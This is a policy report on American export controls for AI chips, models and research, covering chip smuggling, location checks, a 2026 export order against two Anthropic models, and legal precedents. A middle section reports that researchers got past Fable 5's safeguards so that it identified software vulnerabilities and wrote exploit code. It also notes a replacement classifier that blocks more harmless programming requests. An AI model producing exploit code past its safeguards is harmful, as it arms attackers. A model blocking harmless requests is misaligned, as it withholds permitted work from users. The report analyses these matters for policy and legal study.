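The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add a company to the Entity List without proving a crime. According to the bureau, it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025) notes that listing usually amounts to a ban, because BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial.

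The list works only if sellers recognize the companies on it. A listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name, so in September 2025 BIS automatically extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended that rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) reports that the suspension has been extended. BIS must therefore add related companies by name. CyberScoop describes one round of additions, in which BIS listed Chinese companies it accused of helping Sugon, a supercomputer maker already on the list.

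In an *end-use check*, officials visit a buyer to see whether it has the goods and is using them as promised. However, the buyer can move the chips soon after the visit, and in some countries inspectors need the host government's cooperation. To learn who is renting the chips, inspectors would also need to see customer contracts and usage logs.

Know-your-customer checks are meant to supply this information. A provider can verify a company's registration, bank account and stated owners, but it may not be able to tell that a new Singapore firm is renting on behalf of someone in Shenzhen. Providers also lose money when they turn customers away. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data center operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A center with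 10,000 H200s could meet that condition and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the number that now triggers a license.

#### Checking a chip's location

*Location verification* uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it could be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a key that only that chip holds. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so a server in Kuala Lumpur could not get an answer from a chip in Beijing, over 4,000 kilometers away, in less than about 40 milliseconds.

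The method gives a chip's maximum distance from a trusted server, so officials need such servers near every place where chips may lawfully be. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place. A chip disconnected from the internet won't answer at all, and a law would have to specify what happens then. Even a perfect location check would not detect remote access, since a rented chip can stay in Malaysia while a customer uses it from another country.

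The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to "blanket mandates" for mechanisms that are untested and may not be feasible. This concern is reasonable for elaborate features, such as a remote off switch, which hackers might also exploit. It is less convincing for a simple location check, because Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

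#### Fines and prosecutions

Civil penalties can reach $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Compute Law Blog. For a $100 million shipment, the maximum would be $200 million. One of the largest recent penalties was for exports of chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Applied Materials would pay $252 million for exporting such equipment illegally. A fine like this can make an established company more careful, but a smuggler using a shell company can dissolve it before anyone collects the fine.

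Prosecutors can seek prison sentences, but usually only after the chips have left the country. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, a sum that would buy only a few thousand of them.

### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody records smuggled chips at customs, so any total has to be inferred. Grunewald and Fist published an estimate for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). They used reported deals and other partial evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

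The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving. At the lower end, the smuggled chips would together make one modest cluster. At the median, they would be enough for a frontier training run if one developer had them all, but they probably end up with many buyers in small lots. The number also doesn't directly measure lost control, because some chips may serve ordinary businesses and others may break down without the manufacturer's support.

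The Financial Times, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade, reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost $40,000 to $60,000 with its share of a server, that would be about 17,000 to 25,000 chips, or 67,000 to 100,000 a year at the same pace. This estimate is within the think tank's range, but it is a minimum because it covers only the deals reporters found. Chips have continued to turn up where they should not be, including Nvidia's newer B300 chips in a data center used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware.

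### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. They cite New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months on suspicion of smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

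The case became a political scandal on 29 October 2026, when The Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned, but returned to the job 11 days later. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, influenced his decisions.

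The public record doesn't establish how many chips, if any, Megaspeed diverted. The Commerce Department didn't need to prove smuggling to list the company, yet about a year passed between the handover of the case and the listing. That delay is a problem for supporters of chip controls, and it left other sellers without a formal warning from the list. A location check would have helped if Megaspeed had moved chips into China. If it had kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese users, only customer records would have shown the rentals.

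### The same tools inside the United States

Export law places few limits on chips that never leave the country. The National Law Review points out that the text of the November rule does not cover computing power rented from a data center in the United States. A Chinese company could apparently rent 1,000 H200s in Virginia without the license its supplier would need if the chips were in Malaysia. Other rules still apply, including one that bars Americans from supporting the training of models for certain military uses. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to allow broader monitoring of domestic computing power.

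Controls could start with a register of large clusters. Executive Order 14110 and S. 5616 both set the reporting level at 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. A cluster one-tenth that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in under ten months without appearing on the register. If Congress used the November rule's limit instead, the register would cover clusters as small as 758 H100s, which need only about a megawatt of electricity, and would include many companies and universities. Marin's public training run, for example, used more than twice the number of chips needed to exceed that limit.

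A register would show officials where computing power is and who owns it, but not how it is used. A duty to report large training runs would add that information for developers who complied. Officials could then compare the two sets of records and ask about any large cluster with no reported training run. The explanation would often be innocent, since many clusters run existing models for customers.

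Officials would need information from cloud providers to find a developer who lied. A provider already knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. It may also see patterns in electricity use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, whereas demand for a chatbot rises and falls with the time of day. But a long climate simulation can look much like training. To tell them apart with confidence, someone would have to examine the customer's software or data, which might include patient records or a bank's trading models.

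Records of computing use can reveal a lot even if they leave out the content of the work. A jump in a drug company's computing could suggest a promising discovery, and a startup's rentals could show competitors when its next model is due. Officials could also use the records against a company they disliked. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, who favor governing AI through computing power, warn that badly designed measures could harm privacy and concentrate power.

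Reporting only runs above a high threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, would affect few developers and protect most customers from this monitoring, but it would miss the smaller projects that are easiest to hide. As a compromise, providers could verify all large customers and keep the records themselves, disclosing a customer's name only if the customer passed the reporting threshold or a court ordered it.

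The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials could compare the two figures to spot a data center that uses far more electricity than its declared chips need, or one whose imported chips seem to have been moved elsewhere, without learning anything about its customers.

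## Controls on models and on access to them

Chip controls can make a model harder to train, but they do little about one that already exists. To keep a finished model away from foreign rivals or criminals, a government could control its weights, the service that answers prompts, or individual dangerous answers. American export law treats these three very differently. The differences mattered in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models and the company switched them off worldwide.

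### Weights, services and answers

Suppose an engineer in Toronto, a Canadian citizen, wants to use a model that an American company runs on its own servers.

If the company sends her the weights, it has exported something in the ordinary sense, because she has a file that she can copy and run without the company's help. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. If the engineer works at the company's California office and a colleague gives her the files there, that could still be a deemed export to Canada. The rules call such a disclosure a *release* and attribute it to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

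If a company only lets a foreign customer send prompts to its model, the customer receives text and the weights stay on the server. Officials have traditionally not treated this kind of access as an export. A control on weights alone would therefore hardly affect customers, but it would affect foreign researchers at the company, including some who might be needed to fix a security problem.

A single answer could still be an export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If the engineer asks for help with a controlled hacking tool and the model supplies the missing information, the company has arguably sent her technology. A control on answers would not affect most uses of the model, such as asking for a recipe, but the company would have to recognize each dangerous answer before sending it.

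### The brief control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of advanced closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It also warned cloud providers to look out for customers from certain countries who wanted to train such a model, since the finished weights would be a controlled item.

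The entry exempted published weights, so the control applied only to developers who kept their weights private. A company could need a license to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to post them online for everyone. A practical reason for the exemption is that a license requirement can't bring back files that people have already downloaded.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Commerce Department announced the decision only in a press release. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release was a rule. The regulations remained in print, so companies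 had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore them. By June 2026 officials were not enforcing any listed control on model weights, and there had never been a listed control on using a model.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems) that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

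Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said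 it had received only verbal evidence from the government.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". This included foreign staff at Anthropic's own offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the restriction. He cited legal provisions but did not explain why it was necessary.

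Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. It had little reason to build one earlier, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had advised that cloud providers did not need to ask about their customers' nationality.

Daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an export order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned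 worldwide the next day. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on who else could have Mythos 5.

### What Anthropic changed, and who reviewed the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company made four promises as well:

- to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
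- to report significant jailbreaks to officials quickly and share the fixes for testing
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry

These promises and the better classifier concern the model's safeguards, not its users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to address the department's concerns, especially about access by foreign nationals. Foreign customers regained access to Fable. This suggests that officials mainly wanted stronger safeguards and used export law because it was the power they had.

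Anthropic's own tests also cast doubt on the original alarm. Every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, the Amazon report did not reveal a new ability, though it did show a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic also says CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company is an interested party, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings to weigh against its account.

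Other departments did not formally review the order. Export license applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as Commerce. Kessler told a House committee in July that is-informed letters don't require that review, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said it was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI.

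### Does answering a prompt release technology?

To defend the order in court, the department would first have had to show that export law covers models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as something that helps people develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify one.

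The department would then have had to show that a user who receives an answer has received the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

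Earlier official opinions on cloud services are consistent with this. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes two opinions besides the 2009 advice that rented computing power falls outside the regulations. In 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud provider didn't need deemed-export licenses for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data. In 2014, it concluded that letting people use software online, without downloading it, was not an export of the software.

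The opinions don't settle the question, since BIS wrote each one for a particular set of facts, and none involved a system that composes new technical advice. In the 2009 opinion, BIS distinguishes computing power from technical assistance, such as instructions or consulting, which can be subject to the rules. A dangerous answer from a model is more like consulting than computer rental in that it may supply knowledge the customer lacked, whereas a rented computer runs whatever program the customer brings.

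The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January by 369 votes to 22, also suggests that BIS lacked this power. The bill's definition covers a foreign person who uses an item over a network from a different physical location. The Toronto engineer would qualify, and so might a Canadian in Chicago using a server in Virginia. The model would still have to be an item under export law, and BIS would have to write rules for it.

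Commerce could reply that a model's answers can gradually reveal the model, because competitors use them for distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. If that laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make an ordinary conversation one. But distillation does copy some of what makes the model valuable, so a court might find the comparison inexact.

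### The exception for published material

Export regulations generally don't apply to software and technology that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. The Harvard essay calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5.

The exception fits awkwardly because Anthropic had published access to the model, not the model itself. But the Commerce Department would have had trouble arguing this. If using Fable doesn't transfer the model to the user, Anthropic hadn't published the model, but it hadn't exported it to those users either. If using Fable does transfer the model, Anthropic had transferred it to anyone who signed up. The department could still argue that Anthropic's terms limited what customers did with the product, so it was never available without restriction. Anthropic could hardly have used the exception for Mythos 5,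 because only a few partners had access to it.

### The two clauses in the letter

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on was the military-intelligence clause, section 744.22 of the regulations. It lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by or for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the concern had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the order applied to every foreign person, even a Canadian programmer with no connection to any army, and the firm knows of no precedent for that.

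The department could argue that country limits are useless online because a Chinese intelligence officer can use an account registered in Canada. This is a reasonable argument for checking foreign accounts, and perhaps for restricting them briefly while the company sets up the checks. But it doesn't explain why the department treated Fable 5 as a military-intelligence risk while leaving alone other models that could do the same thing.

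The emerging-technology clause, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, authorizes interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about his use of the clause. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the next part of the same section (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's later testimony only partly answers their question. He may be right that an is-informed letter needs no interagency review, but a control on emerging technology might still need one.

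Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury Department already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but can't use it to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Sanctions law also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The government's best argument

The government's best argument concerns the release of the model's answers rather than of the model itself. Anthropic plainly releases each answer by sending it to the user. If an answer contains information necessary for a controlled hacking tool, the company needs a license to send it to a foreign person. Anthropic can't get a license for each answer because it doesn't know in advance what the model will write, so it relies on its safeguards to stop the dangerous ones. If the safeguards don't work, the only sure way to prevent an unlicensed export is to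 stop foreign access until they do.

Rozenshtein sets out most of this reasoning and concludes that a blanket ban would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the case for acting first persuasive. On that view, officials should stop the deemed export and settle the technical merits afterwards, because an export can't be undone.

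The argument is stronger for restricting Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, than for restricting Fable 5. It is also too broad if weaker models give the same answers, because their developers would be exporting the same information. Lutnick did not make this argument. He named the two models but did not identify any type of answer, or any controlled item that the answers might help someone build. The Harvard essay adds that answers nobody has requested yet may be only "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release.

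### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The first challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers. It used Fable 5 to build its product and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the order.

Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law behind most sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also claimed a contractual right to use the model, and argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" in its filing, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion's chief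 executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he worried that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped its claims after the department lifted the controls. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty, and if the government again withdraws the order within weeks, that case may also end without a ruling.

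BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't resolve the question either, because it concerns chips, which are clearly controlled items, and the June order had no such item as its basis.

### Export law in place of a testing law

The June order worked very well as an emergency measure. Lutnick acted three days after the models' release, and Anthropic complied the same evening. The government review in the American AI Security Act could take 60 days, and even the FRONTIER Act's emergency order would normally require a warning first. If someone had found a way to unlock all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities through Fable 5, a few hours could have made a large difference.

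The main weakness was the lack of a published standard. Anthropic could not look up which jailbreaks justified a recall, and its competitors could not tell whether their own models were next. The four members of Congress asked what criteria the department would use to lift the order and who would decide. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Companies shouldn't set such a standard alone, but officials could adopt or rewrite it so that both sides at least debate the same criteria.

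Anthropic also had no hearing before the order took effect. Lutnick explained how to apply for a license, but the application would have gone to the department that had just restricted the company. A customer such as Legion had no part in the process. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let a developer ask for a hearing.

Export law also restricts access by nationality, which is the wrong criterion for a dangerous product. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, American criminals could have kept using a model that Sacks described as enabling a cyber weapon, while Canadian programmers and Anthropic's own foreign researchers lost access. The shutdown protected Americans from American hackers only because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign.

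The order has also made it harder for companies to treat the pathway in the June executive order as optional, which it was supposed to be. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the pathway. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. This overstates the legal position, since most models have never been subject to such an order, but that may not reassure a company about to release a model.

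Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that is-informed letters usually stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and often lead to a public rule. Commerce could also issue a public rule for models. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items not yet on the permanent list, with technical limits that every developer could read. This would make the rules more equal and predictable, but it would not settle whether access is an export. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies. In the Fable case, for example, officials could have ordered Anthropic to block security-related requests for a week while it repaired the classifier.

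### Why open weights escape

An is-informed letter works only if the recipient still controls the model. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 because the model ran only on servers it controlled. Such a letter could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, which could produce the same exploit, because its Chinese developer had already published the weights.

The law leads to the same result, because published software is generally outside the export regulations. Commerce might try to stop an American developer from publishing a model while its weights are still private, but a ban on publication would raise free-speech questions that an order about a paid service mostly avoids. After publication, officials could still pursue someone who used the model to commit a crime, but they could not require a license for the files.

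The government's voluntary reviews have the same gap. The framework the White House finished in August 2026 apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told AI companies that month they were considering extending it to them.

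## Controls on research findings, code and software tools

Knowledge is the hardest input to control, though some forms of it are easier to contain than others. Someone may need only a page of notes or a good memory to take a training method, while stealing a model means copying a very large file and then finding hardware to run it on.

### Secrets, papers and tools

Training methods that a company hasn't published are trade secrets. They include its mix of training data, the settings that keep a large run stable, and records of failed experiments, which would save a rival from repeating them. A company can protect these secrets for a while by limiting who sees them. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without fully explaining the method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with a paper describing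 its method. The secret had lasted about four months, though OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, so copying may partly explain how soon R1 followed.

Once a paper is published, nobody can take it out of circulation, so a government can only try to influence what researchers publish next. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone can read.

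Some software tools are easier to control than others. Engineers design advanced chips with specialized software from a few suppliers, mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department told these companies they needed licenses to sell the software to China, then lifted the requirement in early July during trade talks. A customer that loses access can keep using an old version but will struggle to design chips for newer manufacturing processes. Free programming tools, like published papers, are hard to withdraw once released.

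AI systems that do AI research are a newer tool. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code to copying short snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that write and edit entire files. A developer that runs such a system on its own servers can refuse people access, but this stops working as a control once someone publishes an equally capable model.

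### Why chip limits depend on methods

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that limits on chips will fail without limits on research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They calculate that someone with 16 hidden H100s would need two years to reach that training limit.

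That protection weakens as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after four years a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ model would need only 1/81 as much. The 16 hidden chips could train it in about nine days. To preserve the two-year delay, officials would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three.

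Finding such small clusters would be very hard. Scher and colleagues expect officials to find data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Eventually consumer computers would be powerful enough, and they consider monitoring those morally undesirable even if possible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required computation about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

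*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) instead proposes lowering the limits on computation as methods improve. This could keep up with steady progress for some years and would leave researchers free to publish. But officials would learn of a sudden jump only after someone had made it, and they would still have to find ever smaller clusters.

The case for guarding methods also depends on how much secrecy slows rivals down. If they rediscover most methods within months, as may have happened with the methods behind o1, secrecy delays them only that long. Chip controls provide some of the same protection, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test whether a new method works at scale.

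### MIRI's proposed research ban

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, decentralized training, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and better chip designs. Chip efficiency matters because chips that use less electricity make a data center easier to hide. An international office would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning officials monitor it, or prohibited. Member countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

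Each country would have an agency to penalize violators and give researchers a secure way to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of illegal research.

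Scher and colleagues think a research ban is feasible because frontier AI development depends on few people. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Most researchers also want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban could discourage them even if officials caught few violators. Governments could pay them to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that compliance is hard to verify, particularly when officials have to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

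Defining the forbidden research is harder still. The draft bans only work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or undermine verification, and it permits research on particular applications such as drug discovery. But the draft's commentary says the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. An alternative text, *Article VIII*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, covers any improvement in the efficiency of using frontier models. That could forbid a company from making its existing chatbot cheaper to run.

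The exemption for applications could also let through research that the ban is meant to stop. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. An official applying MIRI's rule at the time would probably have classified the paper as harmless work on translation.

The authors admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls limits on large training runs alone "a solid start", so a government could adopt those first.

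### Guarding companies' own secrets

A weaker policy would leave researchers free to invent new methods but require frontier developers to protect the ones they keep secret. A security standard could limit each employee to the training code they need for their job, log who copies it, require background checks and keep the most sensitive experiments off the internet. Most proposed laws focus on the theft of model weights, but a method is easier to steal because it can fit in a few pages, too little to trigger an alarm set to detect huge file transfers.

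American law already punishes the theft of trade secrets, but usually after the damage is done. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and related software to a personal account over about a year. The law does less about secrets that employees remember. California, where many leading developers are based, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A former employer will also struggle to prove that an engineer used a remembered secret at a new job.

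Security standards would aim to keep unsupervised developers from catching up with the leading ones. They would raise few free-speech problems, since companies already want to keep these methods secret. But they would keep some staff from seeing each other's work, which slows progress and may cause them to miss safety problems. The standards also wouldn't stop the leading developers from moving toward more dangerous models, which MIRI wants to prevent.

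### Encryption and the courts

Until 1996 the United States regulated most encryption software as a munition. When Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it, the State Department told him he needed a license. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him two to one.

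The *Bernstein* panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas. It found that the licensing rules were an unlawful *prior restraint*, a restriction on speech before publication, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no duty to defend a refusal promptly in court. It said it was not ruling on all software. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place.

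Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that the government can regulate what code does if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test. By then, rules issued in January 2000 let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials.

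The reasoning in these decisions fits AI papers and training code well, because researchers write both partly for each other to read. It suggests that a licensing rule for AI research would need clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. The reasoning fits model weights less well, because people don't read weights to learn ideas.

The practical comparison with encryption is less exact because encryption software ran on any personal computer, so a single leak gave anyone the full benefit, while a frontier training method is of limited use without thousands of chips. A leak is therefore less damaging, which also makes it harder for the government to show the immediate harm from publication that it would need to justify a ban.

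### Intrusion software

About 40 countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013, after companies sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, its members added an entry on "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. The entry covered the systems used to create, deliver and control such software, and the technology for developing it.

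The control on technology alarmed people who defend computers. A researcher who reports a flaw often has to explain how to exploit it, and an attacker could use the same explanation. BIS proposed an American version in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of licenses. BIS dropped the proposal, and American officials reopened negotiations on the entry. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, with a further exception for much defensive work.

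No court ruled on the entry, so it sets no precedent on free speech. But it shows how easily a control can restrict the wrong people when attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. A paper on getting round a model's safeguards, for example, helps both criminals and the developers who want to fix those safeguards. AI rules could copy the exemption for disclosure, although an attacker can also claim to be doing defensive research. The members took four years to amend the entry, and the American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original. An AI method could become obsolete in far less time.

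### The hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats information about making nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment it exists, unless officials release it. This doctrine, known as "born secret", applies even to information that a private person works out without access to classified documents. It is the closest American precedent for a ban on publishing AI research.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred publication. He found that the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, and that the harm would be grave, direct, immediate and irreparable. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing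 much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article.

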